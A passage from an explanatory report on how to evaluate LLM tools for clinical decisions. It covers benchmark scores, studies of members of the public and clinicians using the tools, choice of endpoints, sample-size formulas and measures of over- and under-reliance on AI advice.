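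These results are more useful as a warning than as an estimate of how often clinical tools go wrong. The eight models in the study were small and openly available, and the main one had almost no ability to predict who would need a ventilator. Given one patient who would need a ventilator and one who would not, it assigned the first a higher risk only about 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A stronger model might handle its earlier estimates better. A hospital can check this by testing a tool on a series of questions about the same patient, as well as on separate questions.

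### How the newest models score

The newest models do better than physicians on some difficult tests. *HealthBench Professional* consists of tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, including questions about patients, writing and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and refined the scoring criteria for each task. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, lists its score as 63.4%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 58.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.1%. Physicians' answers scored 43.7, according to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, a list of published results.

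The gap between the newest models and the physicians' answers is large, but the differences among the models are small and depend on the grading. OpenAI graded the Claude models with its own GPT-5.4 and adjusted the scores for answer length.

Tests of diagnosis show a similar advantage. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that a Microsoft tool that reasons step by step was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) reviews such comparisons and concludes that leading models can match or outperform clinicians on selected tasks. It adds that most of the studies used simulated cases, so they do not establish that the models are safe or effective in real care.

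### What happens when people use the answers

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared what LLMs can do alone with what people achieve when they use them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common health problems and revised them until all three agreed on the best course of action on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

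The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group, the controls, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked on up to two scenarios, and each of the four groups provided 600 responses. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions that had influenced their choice.

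Given the full scenarios directly, the LLMs named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The control arm's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM users, so if a third of LLM users named one, about 47% of the control arm did. The control arm and the LLM users did not differ significantly in their choice of action.

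Even the models working alone were much better at naming an illness than at deciding what to do about it. A test that scored only diagnosis would not have detected this gap.

The LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so in about three out of ten the user never saw a correct suggestion. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and in seven of those the user added symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

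Many users who saw a correct suggestion failed to pick it out. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions. The scoring also explains part of the loss, because an answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, which favored longer lists.

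Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. When an LLM played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. Simulated patients and real people also struggled with different scenarios, so researchers could not correct the simulated scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

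The experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones might ask better questions and give clearer advice. Participants received £2.25 each and were not ill, so they may have made less effort than a worried patient would. But the control group worked under the same conditions and did at least as well without an LLM.

### Dividing up the loss

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used data from this experiment to estimate how much accuracy is lost at each step, starting with the benchmark and making it more realistic one change at a time.

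| Situation | Relevant condition named | Loss at this step | What it takes to detect the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers a full description by doctors | 95% | – | – |
| The model answers a single message by a participant | 83% | 12 points | A sample of real users' questions |
| The model converses with a participant | 64% | 19 points | Recorded conversations with real users |
| The participant gives the final answer | 34% | 30 points | A study of users' decisions |

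Raman and colleagues describe the gap between a benchmark and real use as a sum of losses, each caused by an assumption that does not hold. Here the losses are 12, 19 and 30 percentage points, for a total of 61. The first two come from what they call task assumptions, in this case that users write like doctors and ask only one question. The third comes from an outcome assumption, that the user will adopt the model's answer.

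Better benchmarks can reveal the first two losses, which make up about half of the total. A developer could collect messages and conversations from real users and score the model's replies. Bean and colleagues' results suggest that conversations with simulated patients would be a poor substitute. The third loss depends on what people do after reading the replies, so researchers have to observe people's decisions to measure it. The same is true of other assumptions about outcomes, such as that notes rated highly by experts lead to better care.

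Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the size of each loss depends on the order of the steps. If they had introduced conversation before the participants' own wording, the losses of 12 and 19 points might have been different, though they would still have added up to 31. The even split between the two kinds of assumption also depends on the order, because the researchers introduced users' decisions last.

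The loss attributed to each step depends on the order of the steps. In the last step, 34 correct answers remained for every 64 correct suggestions, or about 53%. If people had first seen the model's answers to the doctors' full descriptions, and had kept the same share of correct suggestions, accuracy would have fallen from 95% to about 50%, a loss of about 45 points. The wording and the conversation would then account for only about 16 points. Nobody has run the experiment in that order, so the real figures could be different.

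The 64% is also somewhat uncertain. Bean and colleagues' own count of conversations that mentioned a relevant condition was 66% to 73%, which would make the users' share of the loss a few points larger.

A more important limitation is that all these figures come from one trial with members of the public. Raman and colleagues present them as an illustration and do not expect them to generalize. A nurse practitioner knows which symptoms matter, so would probably lose less than 12 points by describing the patient in their own words. Clinicians should also be better at recognizing a correct suggestion, but AMBOSS reports that physicians in a randomized part of the revised NOHARM study frequently ignored valuable recommendations.

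Raman and colleagues propose that developers publish a short document with each benchmark, stating who wrote the questions, whether the cases were complete, whether the model had a conversation or answered once, and who made the final decision. A hospital could compare the document with its own plans and test the assumptions that do not fit, starting with the easiest to test. For the antibiotic tool, it could collect a few hundred questions its clinicians had typed and check how often they left out kidney function. If they often left it out, the developer could have the tool ask for it or connect the tool to patient records. The hospital would need to study its clinicians' prescriptions to learn whether they followed the improved advice.

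Such a procedure costs more than a benchmark alone. Raman and colleagues argue that testing task assumptions takes only a small sample of real use, and that the results show which larger studies are worth funding. They have not yet tried the procedure or the document in practice.

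## Stating the claim and choosing endpoints

To test whether clinicians prescribe better with the antibiotic tool from the earlier example, a hospital must first decide what "better" means, for which patients, and compared with what. The result can also depend heavily on who judges the care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested an LLM tool at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers thought the tool's advice improved care in 95% of visits, but physicians who examined the same patients found almost as many errors in the care plans after the advice as before it.

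### Turning a vague claim into a testable one

Suppose a developer advertises that its assistant "helps clinicians prescribe antibiotics safely". No study could prove this wrong. If specialists prescribed no better with the tool, the developer could reply that nurse practitioners would. If nobody's prescriptions changed, it could say that clinicians felt more confident. A testable version might read:

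> Nurse practitioners at six named clinics who use version 2.1 of the tool will prescribe a suitable drug and dose for 90% of women over 65 with a suspected bladder infection, compared with 80% for colleagues who use their usual references. The tool will not increase the share of women who receive a drug that is dangerous given their other medicines or kidney function.

The table lists the elements of this claim and the same elements for the Nigerian study. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025) registered that study publicly a week before it began.

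| Element | Antibiotic tool | Nigerian study |
|---|---|---|
| User | Nurse practitioners | Community health workers with a three-year diploma |
| Patients | Women over 65 with a suspected bladder infection | Outpatients of all ages |
| Setting | Six named primary care clinics | Two private clinics in the city of Kano |
| Comparator | Colleagues with their usual references | The same health worker's plan before the advice |
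| Locked version | Version 2.1, with one model, prompt and record connection | OpenAI's o1-mini, in its version of September 12, 2024, with one prompt |
| Expected benefit | A suitable prescription for 90% of patients, up from 80% | Fewer treatment errors, and treatment that fits the test results better |
| Worst plausible harm | Serious bleeding, or a kidney infection that the clinician misses | A severe treatment error |

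The hospital also has to define "suitable" in advance. For example, two pharmacists could check each prescription against the patient's record without knowing whether the prescriber had used the tool.

Many clinicians already consult an LLM, so researchers choosing a comparator need to decide whether to allow this in the control arm. If they forbid it, the trial tests whether the new tool is better than no LLM, whereas allowing it tests whether the tool adds anything to what clinicians have now. The second is probably what a hospital wants to know before paying for a new tool.

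Stating the size of the expected benefit guards against exaggerating the importance of a small effect. In a study with 30,000 visits per arm, a rise in suitable prescriptions from 80% to 81% would very likely be statistically significant, but the hospital might not consider the improvement worth the price. The Nigerian registry entry lists four main endpoints but not how large an improvement the researchers expected.

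The worst plausible harm determines what else the study has to record. A nurse practitioner who asks only about a bladder infection may get an answer that never mentions the kidneys. If the infection has already reached the kidneys, researchers would count a standard prescription for a bladder infection as a success unless they also checked for hospital admissions over the next few weeks.

### What each kind of endpoint can detect

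Rare events and small improvements take more patients to detect. For an endpoint that is a percentage, a common approximation is:

patients per arm ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected shares in the two arms. The factor 7.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as that between p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. For the antibiotic claim, with shares of 0.80 and 0.90, the formula gives 196 patients per arm. With hospital admission as the endpoint, the study would need about 10,800 patients per arm to detect a reduction from 2% to 1.5%.

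Studies of decision quality can be smaller because each clinician can work on several prepared cases. NEJM Journal Watch describes a randomized trial of GPT-4 in which 92 physicians received five cases each. The other sample sizes in the table are illustrative and would need to be larger if patients of the same clinician resembled each other.

| Endpoint | What it detects | How soon | Sample size | How it can mislead |
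|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of advice | Answers that experts find wrong, unclear or unhelpful | Days to weeks | 63 answers per arm for half a point on a five-point scale, if scores have a standard deviation of 1 | Experts may like advice that no user would follow |
| Decision quality | Better or worse choices by clinicians | Weeks to months | 92 physicians with five cases each in the GPT-4 trial | Clinicians may choose differently on a busy day |
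| Process | Changes in tests, prescriptions or referrals | By the end of the visit | 196 patients per arm for a rise from 80% to 90% | Doing more of something may not help patients |
| Harm | Dangerous errors and injuries | Errors at once, injuries within days to years | Often thousands of patients | Researchers may miss injuries they do not look for |
| Patient outcome | Changes in recovery, admission or death | Days to years | 10,800 patients per arm for a fall from 2% to 1.5% | A study that is too small can miss a real effect |
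| Time and workload | Minutes per visit and extra tasks | From the first visit, though users speed up with practice | 392 visits per arm for one minute, if the standard deviation is 5 minutes | A faster visit may leave out a necessary check |
| Cost | Spending on the care that the advice leads to | Days to months | About 1,570 visits per arm for $30, if the standard deviation is $300 | A cheap plan may leave out necessary care |
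| Differences between patient groups | Benefits or harms that fall mainly on one group | As soon as the underlying endpoint | About four times the sample for the overall effect | A study that compares many groups will find some differences by chance |

Testing for a difference between groups takes such a large sample because researchers have to compare two effects, each estimated from only some of the patients. To test whether the tool also helped men and women differently, by a margin as large as the overall effect, the antibiotic study would need about 800 patients per arm, half of them men.

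Harm is also hard to measure because serious events are often too rare for a study to detect. If none of the 300 patients in a study has a serious bleed, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, since the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is then roughly three divided by the number of patients. Researchers can record more events by combining several bad outcomes into one endpoint, as the Kenyan trial did with treatment failure, or by counting dangerous errors whether or not they cause injury.

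Clinicians may not report the errors they see. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, a list of measures from a working group of the Coalition for Health AI, recommends tracking how often clinicians reject advice because it might be unsafe. A low count could mean the advice is safe or clinicians are not noticing the dangers. In the Nigerian study, health workers reported an LLM error in only 0.5% of visits, yet in the exit survey, 10 of the 18 who answered a question about errors said the LLM had made some. Having to explain each report in writing may have discouraged them from reporting errors.

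Time can also be hard to interpret. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that physicians in the GPT-4 trial made better decisions with the chatbot but also spent longer on each case. The extra time might explain part of the improvement, and physicians in a busy clinic might not have it.

CHAI also suggests thresholds, such as at least 90% agreement with specialty guidelines and invented content in fewer than 5% of outputs that cite references. None of the measures on its list is a patient outcome, so a tool could meet every threshold without improving patients' health.

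### Actionability as a reviewer's rating

Some studies list actionability as an endpoint but measure it by expert opinion. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, which tested a tool that explains continuous glucose monitor readings to people with diabetes. The researchers wrote 12 cases based on real monitor data and asked 12 questions about each. Six senior diabetes specialists in the UK each answered the questions for two cases, and the tool, which runs on GPT-5.1, answered all 144.

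Three of the specialists then rated each answer without knowing who or what had written it. They scored six qualities from 1 to 5, including actionability, defined as how clear and feasible the suggested next steps were for the patient. The tool's answers averaged 4.42 for actionability and the specialists' answers averaged 3.43, an estimated difference of 0.99 points (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11).

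Specialists found the tool's suggestions clearer and more practical than those of their colleagues, but no patient read the answers, so the study can't show whether patients would have done the right thing. The researchers had also told raters not to mark down a good explanation for lacking next steps if the question didn't call for any, so some answers could score well on actionability without suggesting an action. The tool also had instructions to avoid recommending dose changes, which are often the most important step in diabetes.

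Individual raters often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if raters give identical scores and close to 0 if their scores are unrelated. For a single rater it was 0.32 on actionability and only 0.09 on clinical accuracy. Averaging three raters' scores raised these figures to 0.59 and 0.22. Much of the agreement probably came from the gap between the tool's answers and the specialists' answers. For overall quality, the single-rater figure was 0.27 across all answers but only 0.05 among those the specialists had written, so the raters barely agreed on which of their colleagues' answers were better. With 864 ratings, a study can estimate an average difference precisely even when individual ratings are unreliable.

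A more direct measure of actionability is what users do after reading the advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on 1,469 primary care visits in Kenya in which clinicians used an LLM tool. In 62% of the visits, the advice had no observable effect on the clinician's decision. The advice would have been beneficial in 362 of those visits, so a panel of experts could have rated it highly even though clinicians did not visibly act on it.

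### Four judgments of the same care plans

The Nigerian study compared several endpoints on the same patients. Each patient first saw one of 21 community health workers, who are often the main providers in understaffed public clinics. The health worker took a history and entered a care plan in the electronic record. The plan could include conditional instructions, such as giving a malaria drug only if the test was positive. The software sent the health worker's note to the LLM with a prompt that listed the clinic's available tests and asked for brief, high-priority advice. The health worker then revised the plan or left it unchanged.

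The researchers therefore had two plans for every patient, one made before the advice and one after. Comparing plans by the same person for the same patient removes most of the variation that makes other studies need large samples. However, people sometimes improve a plan just by looking at it again, and the study had no group that revised its plans without advice, so any improvement could be partly due to the second look.

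Neither plan affected a patient's treatment. For ethical reasons, the health workers did not order tests, give diagnoses or treat anyone. A physician at the clinic then examined the patient independently and decided on the treatment. This protected patients from bad advice, but it also prevented the study from measuring patient outcomes. The health workers may also have planned more carefully than usual, because they knew researchers were watching and no patient was pressing them for a drug.

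| Who or what judged the plans | Basis for the judgment | Sample | Change after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers | Their own visit and the advice | 642 visits | They thought the LLM helped them provide better care in 95% of visits |
| Academic physicians | Written notes and test results | 59 selected patients | Errors in 15.8 percentage points fewer plans |
| On-site physicians | Their own examination and test results | 450 patients | Errors in 0.9 points fewer plans, not significant |
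| Laboratory tests | Results for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia | 354 to 575 patients, depending on the condition | No significant gain in detection |

The health workers approved of the advice, and after reading it they changed the prescriptions in 54% of plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the tests in 33%. A study that used satisfaction or the number of changes as its endpoint would have found a large effect.

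After the test results came back, the on-site physician who had treated the patient compared both plans with their own. These physicians found at least one error in 64.2% of the original plans, which left a lot of room for improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the change in that share runs from a drop of about 4 points to a rise of 2, so a large benefit is unlikely. The share of plans lacking a necessary medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38.3%, and the share lacking care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41.1%, but the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

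The physicians rating the two plans were supposed to see them in random order, labeled A and B, but because of a software fault they always saw the original plan first for almost four weeks. This could have told them which plan was which. It could also have favored the revised plans, because physicians tended to judge the first plan they saw more harshly. The researchers fixed the fault by February 25, 2025, and recorded in their registration that they would discard the earlier ratings. That left 491 of the 660 visits, 450 of them with complete ratings. The researchers kept all 660 visits for direct comparisons of the plans, which did not depend on a physician's opinion.

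Even after the correction, when the physicians guessed which plan had followed the advice, they were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They tended to prefer the plan they believed the LLM had influenced, so opposition to AI does not explain the poor result. Adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the estimates.

Two reviewers from a panel of three academic physicians read the notes for each of 59 patients. The researchers chose these patients because the on-site physician had expected serious harm from the original plan or had rated the two plans very differently. The 15.8-point improvement therefore comes from cases where the advice was especially likely to matter, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.9 points for the larger group.

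The fair comparison is with the on-site physicians' ratings of the same 59 patients. They found errors in 93.2% of the original plans, and the rate was 3.6 percentage points lower for the revised plans, which was not a significant change. The original rate was high partly because their own ratings had determined which patients were selected. With so few patients, the difference between reductions of 15.8 and 3.6 points could just barely be due to chance. The two groups differed more clearly when asked which plan would do less harm. The academic physicians preferred the revised plan for about 38% of patients and the original for 13%, while the on-site physicians preferred the revised plan for about 34% and the original for 41%.

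The researchers reviewed the cases and concluded that patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure probably accounted for the disagreement. The LLM often recommended addressing it. For one patient with joint pain and a blood pressure of 163/107, the LLM first suggested measuring the pressure again and treating it if it remained high.

The academic physicians may have been right. They had four years of postgraduate training and may have been more aware of the strokes and heart disease that high blood pressure causes years later. Or the on-site physicians may have known something that was not in the notes. They had talked to the patients, and may have judged that the treatment would not help with the problem that had brought the patient in, or that the patient would not keep taking the drugs.

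The LLM's prompt partly supports the second reading. According to the prompt, high blood pressure was a low priority unless the patient had signs of severe heart disease, and return visits were rare. Blood pressure drugs work only if patients take them for years. But a clinic's low priority can also be a mistake, and the study can't settle the question because nobody followed the patients to see whether treatment would have lasted or helped. The largest benefit of the advice, as judged by the academic physicians, seems to have come from recommendations that the prompt was meant to restrict.

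Research staff offered tests for three common conditions to patients with relevant symptoms, even if the physician had not ordered them. For each condition, the researchers could then see whether the health worker had planned a test for the patients who turned out to have it, without relying on anyone's opinion of the plans.

| Condition | Patients with the condition | Cases the original plans would have tested | Cases the revised plans would have tested | Change in unnecessary tests |
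|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 22 fewer |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 13 more |
| Anemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 23 more |

An "unnecessary" test here is one for a patient with no relevant symptoms or a negative result. Some of these tests would still have been reasonable, because a clinician can't know the result in advance. The reduction in malaria tests was useful, since the original plans included one for 54% of patients during a dry season in which fewer than 3% had malaria. The malaria case was lost because the health worker misunderstood the LLM's advice. The LLM had correctly advised making sure the test was positive before treating, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

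These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit. The advice led to a test for one of the 45 patients with anemia whom the original plans had missed, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs up to about 12%. The laboratory results also show a weakness in using physicians as the standard. The on-site physicians ordered a test for four of the 49 patients with anemia, no more than the health workers had planned before the advice, so a plan could match the physician's and still miss the condition.

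**Why the advice helped so little.** The researchers used GPT-5 to compare each recommendation with the on-site physician's plan. The tool made about 3.8 recommendations per patient, although the prompt asked for brevity. Of these, 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would have had no clear effect. The health workers followed 34% of the recommendations, and 58% of those brought the plans closer, only slightly more than the 53% expected if they had picked at random.

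Missing information explains some of the bad advice. When the researchers reran the LLM with the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its recommendations about tests improved. But it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

### The cost of following the advice

Running an LLM can be very cheap, but the care it recommends can cost far more. Model fees in the Kenyan safety study came to $7.81 for all 1,469 visits, or about half a cent each.

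Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) summarizes a study by Aran, Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues in *NEJM AI*. They gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 outpatient and emergency visits in the US, without the physicians' plans, and asked for a plan for each patient. They priced the tests and referrals at 2026 Medicare rates. The AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit, 3.2 times the $97 for the physicians' plans. Plans from systems built for medicine were no more restrained than those from general-purpose chatbots.

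TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) adds that the $314 is the average for the 20 general-purpose systems, which individually averaged from $209 to $599. Tests cost $176 in the AI plans and $71 in the physicians' plans, a gap that makes up about half of the total difference. Physicians ordered no tests in 66.5% of visits, and the AI systems added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, often a standard set of blood tests. Prompting the systems to consider cost reduced the excess but did not eliminate it.

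Some of the extra care was useful, since nearly a fifth of the AI plans agreed with clinical guidelines and included something the physician had left out. But a physician may have had good reasons, not recorded in the notes, for not ordering a test. The notes came from MTSamples, a public collection, so the models may have been trained on some of the physicians' plans. That would have made the AI plans more like the physicians' and reduced the cost difference.

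The study's main limitation is that it estimated the cost of the recommended care rather than the care patients received, and clinicians don't follow every recommendation. If they followed a third of the additional ones, as the Nigerian health workers did with recommendations in general, the extra cost would be about $72 per visit instead of $217. Nobody has measured the real figure in these clinics. Researchers would have to compare the bills of patients whose clinicians had the tool with those of patients whose clinicians didn't, and check whether the patients with higher bills were any healthier.

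### When a process endpoint can stand in for a patient outcome

A process endpoint is faster to measure and needs fewer patients, but it is useful only if the change in care helps patients. In the Nigerian study, the share of patients for whom health workers planned an anemia test rose from 9.1% to 14.5%. If the endpoint had been the share of patients tested, the tool would have looked like a clear success, but the laboratory results show that the additional tests found only one more case.

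The best evidence of a link comes from randomized trials in which the action improved the outcome in similar patients. Better outcomes among patients who receive the action aren't enough, since those patients may have been healthier to begin with. A sign of disease that predicts an outcome can also be a poor target for treatment. Doctors used to give some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted a higher risk of death. A large trial that began in the late 1980s found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

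With good evidence for the action, researchers can estimate the benefit of the tool:

expected change in outcome = change in the share of patients who receive the action × effect of the action on each patient

Suppose a treatment reduces the yearly risk of stroke from 5% to 2%, and a tool raises the share of eligible patients who receive it from 60% to 70%. The expected benefit is three fewer strokes per 1,000 eligible patients each year (0.10 × 3 percentage points). A trial would need tens of thousands of patients to detect this difference directly.

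The estimate assumes that the additional patients would benefit as much as those in the original trials. They may benefit less if they are frailer or less likely to take the drug. The estimate also assumes that the tool does no harm in other ways. An antibiotic tool, for example, could improve the choice of drug but make clinicians less likely to look for a kidney infection. A study with a process endpoint should therefore also measure the most serious harms the tool might cause, in all patients who might be affected and not only those who received the right drug.

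Some links between an endpoint and patient outcomes have never been tested in a randomized trial and probably never will be. For example, it would be unethical to assign patients on warfarin to an antibiotic known to interact with it. In such cases, a well-understood mechanism together with consistent studies of bleeding in routine care can be good enough evidence. The link is much weaker for endpoints such as the completeness of notes or the number of possible diagnoses a clinician lists, because improving them does not necessarily change treatment.

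Abaluck and colleagues used such links to build a scale of harm. They estimated from earlier studies how much healthy life is lost to each of several reference errors, and the on-site physicians compared the errors in each plan with these. Failing to treat a child's uncomplicated malaria, for instance, leads to an average loss of 11 weeks. For an unnecessary antibiotic, the researchers used a 23% chance of diarrhea lasting four days, with an 18.8% loss of quality of life from the diarrhea and 4.9% from taking the medicine. The expected loss is therefore 0.23 × 4 days × 0.237, or about five hours. This estimate includes the child's discomfort but not the antibiotic resistance that the drug may encourage, so the true harm is probably greater.

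The scale measures very different errors in the same unit, but the results are imprecise because a few severe errors dominate the average. The physicians estimated that patients would lose an average of 42 days of healthy life because of the original plans, and about six days fewer because of the revised plans (95% confidence interval, 35 fewer to 23 more). A few hundred patients were enough to show that the advice had little effect on how often plans contained errors, but too few to show whether it would increase or reduce healthy life on average.

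## Studies of clinicians using the tool on prepared cases

A hospital can study how clinicians respond to a tool's advice without involving patients. For the antibiotic tool, researchers might write six cases of suspected bladder infection, some in patients with failing kidneys or on warfarin, and ask 50 nurse practitioners what they would prescribe. They would grade the prescriptions instead of the tool's answers, which makes this a clinician-in-the-loop study. On average, physicians in such studies do somewhat better with an LLM than without one. But they often do no better than the LLM alone, and they sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one.

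### Ways to compare clinicians with and without the tool

In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign clinicians to separate groups and give only one group the tool. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared 50 physicians this way. The tool can't affect the control group's answers, and nobody works on the same case twice. But physicians vary widely in skill, and one group may by chance include more of the skilled ones, so the study needs many participants.

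In a crossover study, every clinician works both with and without the tool. One nurse practitioner might do three cases with the tool and then three without it, while a colleague starts without it. Comparing each clinician's results with and without the tool removes most of the effect of differences in skill. However, the first half can affect the second. A nurse practitioner who has seen the tool recommend a kidney test may go on checking kidney function without it, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. Researchers also have to vary which cases come with the tool, because the tool could look better than it is if those cases were easier.

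Researchers can also ask clinicians for an answer, show them the tool's advice and let them revise, as in the Nigerian study. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 46 physicians and a tool for skin disease. The design records every changed answer, so it shows directly whether clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice. But in both studies, some of the improvement may come from considering the case a second time.

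A trial of Prof. Valmed, an LLM tool certified for medical use in the European Union, shows that a before-and-after comparison can mislead. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), Johannes Knitza and colleagues randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three rheumatology cases either with the tool or as they usually would. In the tool arm, the leading diagnosis was right in 22% of cases before physicians used the tool and in 33.3% afterwards. Without a control arm, the tool would have appeared to add 11 percentage points, but the control arm reached 35.0%, so physicians did just as well with their usual methods.

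The point at which clinicians see the AI's output can also change a study's result. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 studies of medical AI, found that clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they answered before seeing the output. A study should probably use the order clinicians will follow in practice. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany typically described forming their own view and then using an LLM to check it.

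Clinicians don't always follow the planned order. Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomized 70 clinicians in a trial of a system in which the clinician and the AI assess a case independently and the AI then combines the two assessments. Their preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, reports that six participants, all in the arm that used the AI as a second opinion, departed from the instructions. Some pasted in the case without their own assessment. The researchers kept these participants in the analysis, which is sensible because busy clinicians will take the same shortcuts.

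A good tool makes few errors, so a small study may contain too few to show how clinicians react to them. Researchers can solve this by planting wrong advice, as Ihsan Qazi and colleagues did in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Bihorac (2026) describes one of their cases in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*: a woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle disease. The planted advice suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case.

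Researchers who plant errors in a tool's advice can randomly assign who sees them, which gives a fair estimate of the damage they do. This design can't show how often the damage would occur in practice, because the researchers choose the number of errors. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than a tool's own. Chanda and colleagues used their tool's own errors and did not tell the physicians in advance that some answers would be wrong.

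### Why 300 answers can count as 150

If 50 nurse practitioners each work on six cases, the study has 300 answers, but these contain less information than answers from 300 different people. Someone who always checks kidney function will tend to do well on all six cases. The correlation between answers by the same person measures this resemblance. It is 0 if one person's answers are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if they are all equally good or bad. The design effect is the factor by which the sample has to grow to make up for it:

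design effect = 1 + (answers per person − 1) × correlation

With six answers from each nurse practitioner and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so the 300 answers carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. Doubling the number of cases to 12 would give 600 answers, equivalent to only about 188 independent ones. Doubling the number of nurse practitioners would also give 600 answers, but these would be equivalent to 300. Recruiting more nurse practitioners therefore increases the effective sample size much more than giving each of them more cases.

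The formula applies when all of a person's answers are in the same arm, so not to a crossover or before-and-after study.

Answers to the same case also tend to be similar, because some cases are harder than others or suit the tool better. So a trial with three cases is weak evidence about other cases, however many physicians take part.

### A worked example of reliance

In a hypothetical example, a clinician works on 100 cases before and after seeing a tool's advice. The clinician alone gets 70 right, and the tool alone gets 85 right.

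| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right at first | 63 | 7 |
| Clinician wrong at first | 22 | 8 |

The advice can correct the clinician in 22 cases and mislead them in seven. If the clinician accepts the advice in 11 of the 22 cases and four of the seven, the final score is 70 + 11 − 4 = 77.

Chanda and colleagues used two measures of reliance that can be calculated from this table. Relative AI reliance is the share of useful corrections that the clinician accepts, here 11 of 22, or 50%. Rejecting the other half is under-reliance. Relative self-reliance is the share of harmful corrections that the clinician rejects, here three of seven, or 43%. Accepting the other 57% is over-reliance. Ideally, both measures would be 100%, and the clinician would get 92 cases right.

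Clinicians who behave differently can reach the same final accuracy. A cautious clinician who accepted seven useful corrections and no harmful ones would also score 77, as would a trusting one who accepted 14 useful corrections and all seven harmful ones. Clearer explanations might help the cautious clinician but could be dangerous for the trusting one if they made wrong advice more convincing. A clinician who adopted every answer would score 85, higher than any of the three, but would not necessarily be safer, because the seven harmful corrections might include the most dangerous errors.

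### What the tool's score on its own adds

Some trials add a third arm in which the tool answers the cases by itself. The tool's score helps explain a disappointing result. If the tool alone does much better than clinicians who use it, the clinicians are not getting the full benefit of its advice, and a better interface or more training might help. If the tool alone does poorly, the developer has to improve it.

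The third arm, which tests the tool alone, leaves out most of what happens before a question reaches the tool. Researchers usually paste in a complete case written by an expert, often with a prepared prompt. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the models were less accurate when members of the public described the case in their own words. Accuracy should fall less when clinicians describe the case, but a high score for the tool alone is still weak evidence that it could work unsupervised.

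The third arm, in which the model works alone, is often small too. In a 2025 trial of GPT-4 for treatment decisions, researchers ran the model five times on each of five cases, which gave only 25 answers. The model alone scored 0.9 percentage points higher than physicians who used it, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.2 points lower to 9.0 points higher.

Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* that students with an LLM were more accurate than both students without one and the model alone.

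### Results on diagnosis and treatment

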